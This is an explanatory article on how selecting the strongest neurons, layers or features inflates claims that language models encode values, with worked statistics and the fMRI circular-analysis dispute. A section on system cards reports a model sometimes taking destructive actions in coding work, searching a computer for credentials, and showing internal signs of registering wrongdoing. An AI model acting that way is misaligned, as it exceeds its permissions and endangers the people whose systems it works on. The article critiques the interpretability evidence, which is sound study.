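# Circular analysis and inflated effects in claims that language models encode values

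## How a model is said to encode a value

Circular analysis, also called double dipping, means using the same data to choose what to measure and to measure it. Researchers in brain imaging argued over the error around 2009. It now matters in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Interpretability researchers often report that a large language model "encodes" a value such as care, fairness or tradition. They usually search thousands of internal parts of the model, keep the few that react most to moral text, and report how strongly those few react. If they use the same text to choose the parts and to measure them, the reported reaction tends to be too strong.

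### The parts, and how researchers read and change them

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector of thousands of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the new hidden state as the sum of the old one, the output of an attention block and the output of a feed-forward block. Many papers call this running total the residual stream. In the sentence "The girl laughed at the boy who had fallen", the hidden state at the last token may contain information about the girl's cruelty, but the hidden state at "girl" cannot, because the model has not yet processed the word "laughed".

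A neuron is one number inside a feed-forward block, and it might be high for sentences about cruelty. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so it could bring "laughed" forward to "fallen", which together make the scene unkind. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to get around this problem. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a very large set. Each vector in the set is an SAE feature, and one of them might activate for bullying. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, an SAE usually has 16 to 128 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that makes between 65,536 and 524,288 features at a single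 layer.

Two further tools work on the hidden state as a whole. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a sentence describes harm, from a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers. Researchers can also compute a difference-in-means direction, without a classifier, by averaging the hidden states for harmful scenes and subtracting the average for harmless scenes. The resulting vector points from harmless to harmful, and the position of any new hidden state along it serves as a harm score. Neurons, heads, layers, directions and SAE features are all units, meaning that a study can pick one out and report on it.

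Probes and averages measure what happens inside the model without changing it. Steering changes the hidden state *h* to *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where *v* is a direction and α is the strength. Steering towards harm might make the model judge the laughing girl more severely. Ablation replaces a unit's output with zero, its average, or its output on another text. If the model then stops calling the laughter unkind, the unit was probably needed for that judgement. But Rai and colleagues warn that zeroing a unit can put the model into a state that never occurred in training, which may by itself make its answers worse.

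### Two lists of values

*VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering models towards chosen values, defines values as "abstract, trans-situational principles" that show what people find important and guide trade-offs when norms or incentives conflict. It takes its list of values from two psychological theories, the two that studies of language models use most.

Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that care and fairness form an "individualizing" cluster and the other three a "binding" one. A later revision of the theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Proponents of a rival theory, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, argue that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm. Studies of people often find several moral dimensions,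 but these are correlated. This makes a "care unit" hard to identify in a model, because a unit that responds to care will often respond to fairness as well, and a unit that detects only harm could be mistaken for a care unit or a fairness unit.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values lists ten values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, describe them as motivational goals that researchers observe across cultures. The ten lie on a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism side by side and conflicting ones such as universalism and power on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (2026) uses the circle to test steering vectors. A vector that captures what a value means should relate to the vectors for the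 other values as the circle predicts, whereas a vector that works through some shortcut need not. Testing all ten values in every layer of a 32-layer model takes 320 comparisons, and testing individual neurons would add more.

### Testing one neuron

Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher chooses one neuron in advance and records its activation on 50 moral prompts and 50 neutral ones. The activation averages 1.3 on the moral prompts and 1.0 on the neutral ones, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group.

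The effect size measures how large the difference is. Cohen's *d*, the most common version, divides the difference in means by the pooled standard deviation, which here gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The two averages are half a standard deviation apart, so the two groups of prompts still overlap a good deal. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary if the researcher drew fresh prompts of the same kinds. Here it is √(0.6²/50 + 0.6²/50) = 0.12.

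The null hypothesis is that the neuron's true average is the same for both kinds of prompt. The observed difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero. If the null hypothesis were true, about 1.4 per cent of such experiments would show a difference at least that large in either direction. This probability, 0.014, is the p-value. Because it is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, the researcher would call the result statistically significant.

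A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it is a poor guide to the size of an effect. With 5,000 prompts of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.012, and a difference of only 0.03 (*d* = 0.05) gives nearly the same p-value. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent, but fifty rewordings of one story about a bully are closer to one independent prompt than to fifty.

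Most important here, the calculation assumes that the researcher chose the neuron before seeing its activations. If she had searched ten thousand neurons and picked this one because it showed the largest difference, 0.014 would be the wrong probability, and the *d* of 0.5 would probably be too high. Statisticians call this kind of overestimate the winner's curse.

### Search, measure, name

Published claims about values usually start with a search, in which the researcher scores every unit and keeps the best, rather than with a neuron chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe a common method for SAE features. The researcher takes a feature's average activation on texts that show the concept, subtracts its average on texts that do not, and keeps the features with the highest scores. The researcher then measures how strongly the chosen features respond, or how well they distinguish moral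 text from neutral text, and finally names them, for example "care features".

The score in that recipe is already an effect, so a researcher who ranks features by it and then reports the same score for the top features, from the same texts, has used the same data for selection and measurement. Units are usually named from the passages on which they are most active. Yu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 summarise such passages and people check the summaries, and they treat steering as their main evidence of moral relevance. Looking only at the most active passages can hide weaker responses. A feature that is most active on cruelty to children may be half as active on any mention of injury, including in sport, and those passages would not show this.

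The unit is only one of the things that a researcher can choose by looking at results.

| Choice | What is open in a search for "care" |
|---|---|
| Unit | Which neuron, head, direction or SAE feature, out of thousands |
| Layer | Any of several dozen, read at the last token or averaged over the text |
| Sign | Whether a rise or a fall in activation counts as the response |
| Number of units kept | The top 10, the top 100, the top 1 per cent |
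| Steering strength | Anything from no visible change to broken sentences |
| Prompt set | Which stories count as care, and whether the contrast is neutral text, bad manners or another value |

Researchers openly report several of these choices. Han and colleagues steered at a range of layers and strengths, saw the strongest effects on a values questionnaire in the middle layers, and chose their layer and strength accordingly. Yu and colleagues picked their steering layer by a dose–response criterion, meaning how behaviour changed with steering strength. Choosing this way is not wrong in itself, since steering requires a choice of layer, but the analysis becomes circular when the effect used to make the choice is also reported as the result.

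A choice of 32 layers, two signs, three cut-offs, five strengths and two prompt sets gives 1,920 possible versions of the analysis, before counting units. Trying just four of them and keeping the best is enough to inflate the reported effect.

### Four claims in one word

"Encodes" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often does duty for another.

The weakest claim is that a value can be decoded, meaning that a probe can predict from the hidden state whether a text involves care. Zhang and colleagues write that "decodability is not causality". A probe with enough training examples may also learn the task by itself, so its accuracy reflects the probe as much as the model. Successful decoding also does not show which property the probe detected, since it may have responded to the word "hurt" rather than to care.

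To call a unit selective for care is to claim that it responds more to care than to things that resemble care, so the strength of the claim depends on which things are compared. A unit that separates cruelty from weather reports might be responding to unpleasantness, or merely to the presence of people. A guest insulting the cook is a harder comparison because it is unpleasant and involves people but is not a serious moral wrong. Yu and colleagues include violations of social convention as a control for this reason.

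The claim that a unit affects behaviour is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. *BACH-V* (2026) used probes that told values from one another in all three of its tests, in which models interpreted value concepts in the abstract, recognised values in concrete events, and reasoned about decisions. Steering had clear effects on the events and the decisions but no significant effect on the abstract concepts, even though the probes had succeeded there too. Interventions also differ in what they establish. Ablation finds units that are necessary for a behaviour, as Rai and colleagues put it, while restoring a single unit in an otherwise corrupted run finds units that are sufficient to bring some of it back. A causal effect does not prove that a unit is selective for values, since ablating a unit that handles grammar will impair the model's moral answers along with everything else.

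The strongest claim is that the model holds the value. Under the definition in *VALUEFLOW*, a model that holds care as a value would give it some priority across situations, including those where it conflicts with another of the model's goals. Yu and colleagues contrast an internalised moral framework with "moral mimicry", the reproduction of patterns from training text with no stable organisation behind them. Good evidence for the weaker claims does not settle this one. A model needs some representation of cruelty both to write a convincing villain and to refuse to help a real one, so models with very different characters could have a highly selective cruelty detector, even one that strongly influences the output.

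### Features as evidence of character

In the documents they publish about new models, laboratories have begun to infer a model's character from its internal features. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so in its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. To find out why the model sometimes took destructive actions in coding work, Anthropic's researchers steered it with many directions for emotions and personas, and with SAE features whose interpretations sounded relevant. Three groups had reliable effects. Oddly, "peaceful" and "relaxed" directions made destructive actions more frequent, while frustration, paranoia and perfectionism made them rarer.

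Transcripts without steering provide independent support for this, since the activations just before destructive actions showed the same pattern. However, Anthropic's 95 per cent confidence intervals for the effect sizes account only for chance variation in which scenarios were sampled. They don't account for selecting groups from a large panel because their effects were reliable, unless someone measures those effects again on new scenarios.

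The same card has a feature that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code". In one transcript, the model was searching a computer for credentials. Adding the feature suppressed the search, often because the model stopped and refused. Subtracting it also suppressed the search, but the model continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate steering increased misconduct and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing the forbidden act and also carrying a negative connotation, which at high strength engages "a guilt/refusal circuit". A researcher who chose the sign and strength after seeing the results could therefore have reported the feature as either temptation or conscience. As support for its interpretation, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative and high in arousal. The top three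 are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction. How strongly this supports the interpretation depends on how similar an arbitrary feature would be to its closest match among the same emotions. The evidence for guilt is much weaker than the evidence for refusal, which was observed in the model's behaviour.

By June the language was firmer. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". Much of the detailed evidence comes from a tool that turns hidden states into short verbal descriptions. Anthropic cautions that the tool can hallucinate, and that its output alone indicates an association with a concept but does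 not establish that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. Such output supports a claim about what can be decoded from the hidden states, which is much weaker than the claim that the model is "aware".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again lists "awareness of wrongdoing" as one of ten patterns. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts behind the list as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model. The AI investigator that read them was tasked with finding places where internal states differed from the model's words or went beyond its behaviour. Such a search can find real cases, but it doesn't estimate how common they are. Without running the same procedure on harmless transcripts, it is hard to know how often the tool would produce talk of wrongdoing anyway.

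The difference matters in practice because a model that registers a rule and breaks it needs different training from one that never registered it. Anthropic also presents these readouts as a check on whether its pre-release alignment assessment is reliable.

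## How selecting the strongest units inflates their measured effect

If a researcher chooses a neuron in advance, her estimate of its effect is as likely to be too high as too low. If she instead measures many neurons and keeps only those with large estimates, she keeps a weak neuron only when chance has raised its estimate. The estimates she keeps therefore tend to be too high. A short formula gives the size of this bias.

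### The bias from a cut-off

Call the neuron's true effect μ. This is the value the researcher would find with an unlimited supply of prompts of the same kind. Her estimate is μ plus a chance error, and *s* is its standard error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate equals μ + *sZ*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). She reports the neuron only if the estimate exceeds a threshold *c*, which happens when *Z* exceeds

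*a* = (*c* − μ) / *s*.

So *a* is the distance from the true effect up to the threshold, counted in standard errors.

Write φ(*a*) for the height of the standard normal curve at *a*, and Φ(*a*) for the probability that *Z* falls below *a*. The neuron then passes with probability 1 − Φ(*a*). To get the average of *Z* in the cases where it passes, integrate *z*φ(*z*) from *a* to infinity and divide by 1 − Φ(*a*). The slope of the curve at *z* is −*z*φ(*z*), so the integral comes to exactly φ(*a*). The expected value of a reported estimate is therefore

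μ + *s* · φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)).

Everything after μ is bias, which is always positive and grows as the threshold rises above the true effect. It is 0.8 standard errors when the effect sits exactly on the threshold (*a* = 0) and 1.53 when *a* = 1. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives an example where *a* = 1. A language model rewrites its own instructions, and the new version is truly worse by one standard error. The loop keeps the new version only if it scores better than the old one on a test set. When such a rewrite is kept, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

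Searches for moral neurons often accept a strong response in either direction, so the threshold applies to the absolute value of the estimate. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that this selection always biases the estimated size of the effect upward. The bias increases with the standard error and the threshold, and decreases as the true effect grows. Ignoring the sign inflates an effect even without a threshold. For example, a neuron with no true effect has an average absolute estimate of 0.8 standard errors.

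### Ten thousand neurons

Suppose a researcher runs the invented experiment, with 50 moral and 50 neutral prompts, on 10,000 neurons, none of which responds to moral content. In units of Cohen's *d*, the standard error is about √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. She keeps every neuron with a two-sided p-value below 0.001, which requires an estimate at least 3.29 standard errors from zero, so *c* = 0.66. About 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 neurons pass. With *a* = 3.29, φ(*a*) is 0.00178 and 1 − Φ(*a*) is 0.0005, so the bias is 3.55 standard errors and the mean apparent |*d*| is 0.71. She would therefore report about ten "moral neurons" with an average effect just below 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, even though the true effect is zero for every neuron.

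If every neuron has a true *d* of 0.2, which is small but real, then *a* = (0.66 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 2.29. Only about 1.1 per cent of the neurons pass, and their average measured *d* is 0.2 + 0.2 × 2.63 = 0.73, about 3.6 times the true value.

The same calculation for larger prompt sets, with the p-value cut-off held at 0.001, gives these averages:

| Prompts per group | Standard error of *d* | Smallest \|*d*\| that passes | Mean reported, true *d* = 0 | Mean reported, true *d* = 0.2 | Mean reported, true *d* = 0.5 |
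|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 0.063 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With 50 prompts per group, the reported effect hardly depends on the true effect. Neurons whose true effect is zero, weak or fairly strong all have reported effects between 0.71 and 0.77, because the selection threshold almost entirely determines the reported value.

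Confidence intervals don't protect against this inflation. Van Zwet and Cator proved that if a test has less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting an effect, the 95 per cent intervals around its significant results contain the true value less than 95 per cent of the time. In the example, none of the intervals around the selected estimates contains the true value of 0.2. Each interval extends 0.39 either side of its estimate, and no positive estimate below 0.66 is selected, so the lowest interval around a positive estimate starts at 0.27.

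With 5,000 prompts per group, a neuron with a true *d* of 0.2 lies almost seven standard errors above the threshold, so practically every such neuron passes and the bias vanishes. About ten neurons with no effect also pass, but their average measured |*d*| is 0.07, too small to be considered strong. However, 5,000 prompts may not be enough for smaller effects, because the factor of overstatement depends on the true effect only through its ratio to the standard error, as van Zwet and Cator show. A true *d* of 0.05 measured with 5,000 prompts therefore comes out about 1.5 times too large, the same factor as for a true *d* of 0.5 measured with 50.

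An inflated estimate can also make the next study too small. A researcher who trusted the 0.73 would calculate that she needed about 30 prompts per group for an 80 per cent chance of confirming the effect. If the true *d* is 0.2, a study of that size has a 12 per cent chance of detecting it, and she would need nearly 400 prompts per group to reach 80 per cent. If the follow-up failed, she might well conclude that the original result was a fluke, when the effect was real but weaker than she had reported.

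### False positives and exaggerated true effects

These examples contain two different mistakes. Reporting that a neuron responds to moral content when it does not is a false positive. Reporting *d* = 0.73 for a neuron whose true *d* is 0.2 overstates a real effect.

A single search usually selects some neurons with no effect and some with a real but overestimated one. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 neurons have no effect and 1,000 have a true *d* of 0.2. About nine of the neurons with no effect and eleven of the others pass the 0.001 cut-off. The estimated *d* of these twenty averages 0.72, and the estimates can't be used to tell which neurons have a real effect. On fresh prompts, the nine would average zero and the eleven would average 0.2, so the average for all twenty would fall to about 0.11.

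The epidemiologist John Ioannidis wrote about each problem separately. His better-known paper, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, is about false positives. It gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. A result that barely reaches statistical significance raises the probability that a variant is one of them from about 1 in 10,000 to only about 12 in 10,000.

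Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, argues that even a true effect is likely to be overestimated if it had to cross a threshold to count as a discovery and the study had too little power, meaning too small a chance of detecting the effect. He simulated studies of an exposure with a true odds ratio of 1.25, which means the odds of exposure are a quarter higher among people with a disease than among people without it. Among the simulated studies that reached significance, the median odds ratio was 1.29 with 1,000 people per group, 1.60 with 250 and 2.73 with 50. He also notes that some discovered effects are underestimated, for instance when errors in classifying people dilute a real association. A neuron study could underestimate an effect in the same way if some of its "moral" prompts are not about morality.

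In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) showed how to calculate the size of the second mistake. Their exaggeration ratio is the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. At 80 per cent power, the usual target in public health research, the ratio is 1.12, which is little cause for concern, but exaggeration becomes a problem below 50 per cent. The ratio is about 1.4 at 46 per cent power in the simulations of *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, and about 2.9 at 13 per cent power in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020).

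The true effect is unknown, so Gelman and Carlin ask researchers to take a plausible value from outside the study. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, which found that the first-born children of the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to be girls than those of other parents, with a p-value of 0.015. Other research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. If the true difference were as large as 1 point, a statistically significant result from a survey of this size would be 8 times too large on average and would have a 19 per cent chance of having the wrong sign. The result would be 25 times too large on average if the true difference were 0.3 points, and 77 times too large if it were 0.1 points.

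*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* acknowledges that selective reporting inflates effects, but instead of the ratio it recommends stating a critical effect size or adjusting the estimate for bias. The critical effect size is the smallest estimate that could have reached significance, which is 0.66 in the neuron example. Unlike the ratio, it requires no guess about the true effect. A reader who sees an average of 0.73 beside a critical value of 0.66 can tell that the cut-off largely determined the average.

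### Why a stricter p-value makes the size worse

A researcher who runs 10,000 tests may tighten her significance threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, requiring a p-value below 0.000005. This controls false positives very well. But for neurons with a true *d* of 0.2 and 50 prompts per group, the stricter threshold further inflates the estimated effect of those that pass.

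| Cut-off (two-sided p) | False positives per 10,000 neurons with no effect | Smallest \|*d*\| that passes | Mean reported \|*d*\| when the true *d* is 0.2 | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 3.6 |
| 0.000005 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 4.8 |

The corrected p-value tests whether there is any effect at all. The correction makes the significance threshold stricter without changing the estimates, so the neurons that still pass are the ones whose random errors inflated their estimates most. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) points out that even a 550 per cent exaggeration does not count as an error in the standard theory of hypothesis testing, which counts only wrong decisions about whether an effect exists. The guide also notes that significant samples tend to understate the standard deviation. This inflates Cohen's *d*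 further, but only slightly with 50 prompts per group.

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) reports this pattern in real brain scans, where stricter thresholds selected correlations that chance had inflated more. A paper that reports "*d* = 0.96, significant after correction for 10,000 tests" may therefore be correct that the neuron responds to moral prompts but overstate the size of the effect by a factor of nearly five.

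### The best of many layers

Many studies measure the same effect at every layer, without applying a threshold, and report the layer where it is largest, which also inflates the result. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives the general reason. The highest of several estimates is, on average, at least as large as the highest of their individual averages, because taking the maximum favors upward errors over downward ones.

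Suppose all 32 layers of a model separate moral from neutral prompts equally well, and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the layer with the largest measured effect then overstates its true effect by the expected maximum of 32 standard normal variables times the standard error. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral, which for the maximum of *n* variables reduces to *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x* over all real *x*. For *n* = 32, it is 2.07. If the true *d* is 0.5 in every layer and the standard error is 0.2, the largest measured *d* would average 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.2 = 0.91.

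The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Hu and Tang give 1.03 standard errors for the best of 4 and 1.77 for the best of 16, and for 10,000 independent neurons it would be about 3.85. Even keeping the best of four versions of an analysis adds about one standard error, if the versions are equally good and their errors are independent. Choices that look harmless can change a result substantially. Ioannidis took one simulated dataset of 250 people and varied which random variable he adjusted for, whom he excluded, and how he classified five doubtful cases, and the odds ratio ranged from 1.48 to 2.88.

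In a real model, the layers' errors are correlated. Every layer processes the same prompts, and each hidden state contains most of the one before it, so an unusually vivid story about a bully may raise the estimate at many layers together. An error that all layers share cannot affect which layer has the highest estimate. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the overstatement shrinks from 2.07 standard errors to 2.07 × √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.65 standard errors, and the best layer's estimate in the example would be 0.63 instead of 0.91. The shared error remains in the estimate, though, and it also becomes a bias if the researcher writes up the result only when the whole curve looks impressive.

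True differences between layers also reduce the bias. If one layer is far better than the rest, it will be selected whatever the measurement errors, so selecting it adds almost no bias. In the simulations of Berman and colleagues, who compared treatments in randomised experiments, the uncorrected estimate of the winner performed best when the options differed by a *d* of 0.8. They also distinguish between overstating the true effect of the selected layer and overstating the true effect of the best layer. The difference between the two overstatements is the effect lost by picking the wrong layer. A claim about what layer 14 encodes is about the selected layer, so the first overstatement, which is the larger, is the one that matters.

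### Comparing models at a layer chosen for one of them

Choosing a layer by its results in one model can create an apparent difference between two models with the same true effect. Suppose that models A and B both have a true *d* of 0.5 at all 32 layers. A researcher finds that A's measured *d* is highest at layer 14 and compares the two models there. If the errors are independent, the measured *d* at the chosen layer averages 0.91 for A. It averages 0.50 for B, because the researcher didn't use B's results to choose the layer. The difference of 0.41 is entirely noise, but it could easily be reported as evidence that A represents care more strongly.

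If she measured both models at layer 14 again with new prompts, A would fall back to 0.50 and B would stay where it was. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. How far the top candidate falls depends on how much of the measured spread between candidates comes from true differences. If the layers' true effects have variance *v* and the estimates have independent errors with variance *s*², a layer keeps on average a fraction *v* / (*v* + *s*²) of its measured lead over the average layer. With a standard deviation of 0.1 between the true effects and a standard error of 0.2, the fraction is 0.01 / 0.05, or one fifth, so a layer that measured 0.4 above the average is likely to be about 0.08 above it. Hu and Tang chose the best of four rewritten prompts on 16 test items. On other items, it kept between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured lead over the average rewrite, depending on the model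 and task.

Running both models on the same prompts helps somewhat, because a prompt that happens to exaggerate the effect in A may exaggerate it in B too, and that part of the error cancels. Using more prompts does not remove a second bias, which comes from comparing both models at a single layer. If A truly peaks at layer 14 and B at layer 20, a comparison at layer 14 favours A even when the two peaks are equally high.

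Regression to the mean can also look like an effect of training. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a study of biological neurons in which a manipulation does not change the population as a whole. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity beforehand, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone can produce this pattern. Similarly, if someone picked the neurons of a base model that respond most to moral prompts and measured them again after fine-tuning, their responses would appear weaker even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The neurons that had responded least would appear to respond more strongly. Together, these shifts could be mistaken for evidence that fine-tuning had spread moral processing more evenly through the network.

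### Are prompts cheap enough to make the problem go away?

An interpretability researcher might reply that this is a problem only for people who scan brains or recruit patients. A language model can process another 5,000 prompts in minutes, and in the table above the bias disappears at that number.

This is correct for random noise between prompts, and it is an advantage over brain imaging. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same bias in rankings of language models shrinks with the square root of the number of test items when the leading candidates are closely matched, even if their errors are correlated, so halving it takes about four times as many items. Of the 14 benchmarks the paper examines, the two with the largest estimated overstatement of the top score (3.9 and 3.1 percentage points) had only 50 items each. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final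 prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on the items used to select it than on other items when 16 items were used, and 1 to 5 points higher when 256 were used.

But moral test items often take work to produce. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, first searched for moral attention heads with 73 pairs of phrases. They say their estimates from these pairs are too large, because the same pairs had selected the heads. For their later tests they wrote new pairs and had five people judge whether the difference within each pair was a moral one, like the difference between comforting and mocking a crying child. Of the 89 pairs they had written as moral, 80 passed. With 80 prompts in each group, the standard error of *d* in the two-group design above would be 0.16, much closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one. A language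 model could write 5,000 pairs in an afternoon, but if even careful authors have nine of 89 pairs rejected, unchecked pairs would probably include a good many that are not about morality, or not only about it.

Adding prompts also doesn't correct for a quirk that all the prompts share. Liga and colleagues used moral prompts that ended in "is morally" and neutral ones that ended in phrases such as "is typically". At one layer of a small Llama model, 91 SAE features separated the two kinds, with a mean activation of 0.150 on the moral prompts and 0.001 on the neutral ones. When the researchers swapped the last words, the mean activation was 0.096 on neutral prompts that ended in "morally" and 0.007 on moral prompts that ended in "typically". The features were mostly responding to one word. Using more prompts in the same format would have measured that response more precisely without showing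 that it had little to do with moral content.

The usual standard error does not include error from the choice of prompt template. Suppose that 10,000 neurons have no response to moral content on average across all the ways of phrasing a prompt, but that any particular template shifts each neuron's *d* up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. A researcher uses 5,000 prompts per group and calculates a standard error of 0.02. Because all her prompts come from one template, she has sampled only one template, and the real standard error is √(0.1² + 0.02²), or about 0.10. She set a threshold of 0.066 to let through ten neurons, but about 5,200 pass, and the strongest have a *d* of around 0.4.

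Choosing neurons on a random half of those prompts and measuring them on the other half would not help either, because both halves have the same quirk. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of attention heads that copy names, guards against this by using different names and sentence templates for choosing the heads than for measuring their effect. The "morally" features would have passed a test on new prompts if those prompts had kept the old ending.

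## Circular analysis in brain imaging: the evidence and the dispute

Two 2009 papers argued that brain-imaging researchers often inflated their results by using the same data to choose what to measure and to measure it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, ran common analyses on data that contained no effect. Vul, Harris and colleagues, in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked other researchers how they had calculated their published correlations.

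Both papers concern functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and records a value for each one every two or three seconds. According to Vul and colleagues, one image has between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels. That is too many to discuss individually, and most of the brain has little to do with any particular question, so researchers usually pick a set of voxels, called a region of interest, and report its average. They can pick it by anatomy, such as every voxel in the amygdala, or by function, such as every voxel that responds more to faces than to houses. Picking by function relies on the scan data, so noise in the scans affects which voxels are chosen.

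### Results from random numbers

Kriegeskorte and colleagues began with a real experiment in which people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex reflected the kind of object, the kind of judgement, or both. They used all the scans to select voxels, keeping every voxel whose activity differed between any two conditions with p < 0.001. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the object category and the task more than 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

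They then replaced the brain data with random numbers and got equivalent results. They had chosen the voxels before splitting the data, so the selection favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree between the two halves. When the researchers chose voxels without looking at the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated. A probe would have the same flaw if a researcher used all her prompts to pick its neurons and only then set some aside for testing.

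Their second demonstration used a strict threshold and a region that really was active. They simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels in which a block of 100 responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D, corrected for the number of tests, and found the right region. They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, so about 5 in 100 simulations should have shown a significant difference at the 0.05 level, but 20 did. Some voxels at the edge of the region were selected because noise raised their response to A, while noise in B did not affect the selection.

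The bias therefore also affected a comparison that nobody had used for selection. If a researcher chooses neurons because they respond more to cruelty than to weather reports, those neurons may also appear to respond more to cruelty than to cheating when tested on the same cruelty prompts.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. They found at least one non-independent analysis in 57 of them (42 per cent). Another 20 described their methods too vaguely to tell. The survey did not establish how many of the 57 papers reached wrong conclusions. The researchers could not tell how large the distortions were, and some affected results had no bearing on a paper's main claim.

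Under their proposed rule, a researcher first considers whether she needs to select locations, since she can map the whole brain and report every one. If she does select, she must show that her result would be independent of the selection criterion if there were no effect. Otherwise she must measure on separate data. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, also works, but only if she redoes the selection each time.

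It is hard to show that the way voxels are selected is independent of the test that follows. For example, choosing voxels by the sum of their average responses to A and B can bias a test of the difference between A and B, even though the method seems safe. If there is less data for B, its average is noisier, so the chosen voxels will tend to be those where noise raised the measured response to B. Similarly, if a researcher had 500 stories about care and 50 about loyalty and picked neurons by adding the two average responses, those neurons would appear to respond more strongly to loyalty.

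### Correlations above the ceiling

Vul and colleagues first circulated their paper as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". It was about correlations across people between activity in a brain area and a trait or feeling. In one well-known study of 13 people, distress at being left out of a game correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex.

They doubted such figures because of the reliability of the measurements, meaning how well a measure agrees with itself when someone repeats it. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

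observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Personality questionnaires seldom have a reliability above 0.8, and Vul and colleagues estimated that the reliability of voxel measurements seldom exceeds 0.7. Even if a trait and activity in a brain area were perfectly correlated, the expected measured correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (they give it as 0.74). Many of the 274 significant correlations they collected from 55 articles were higher than that.

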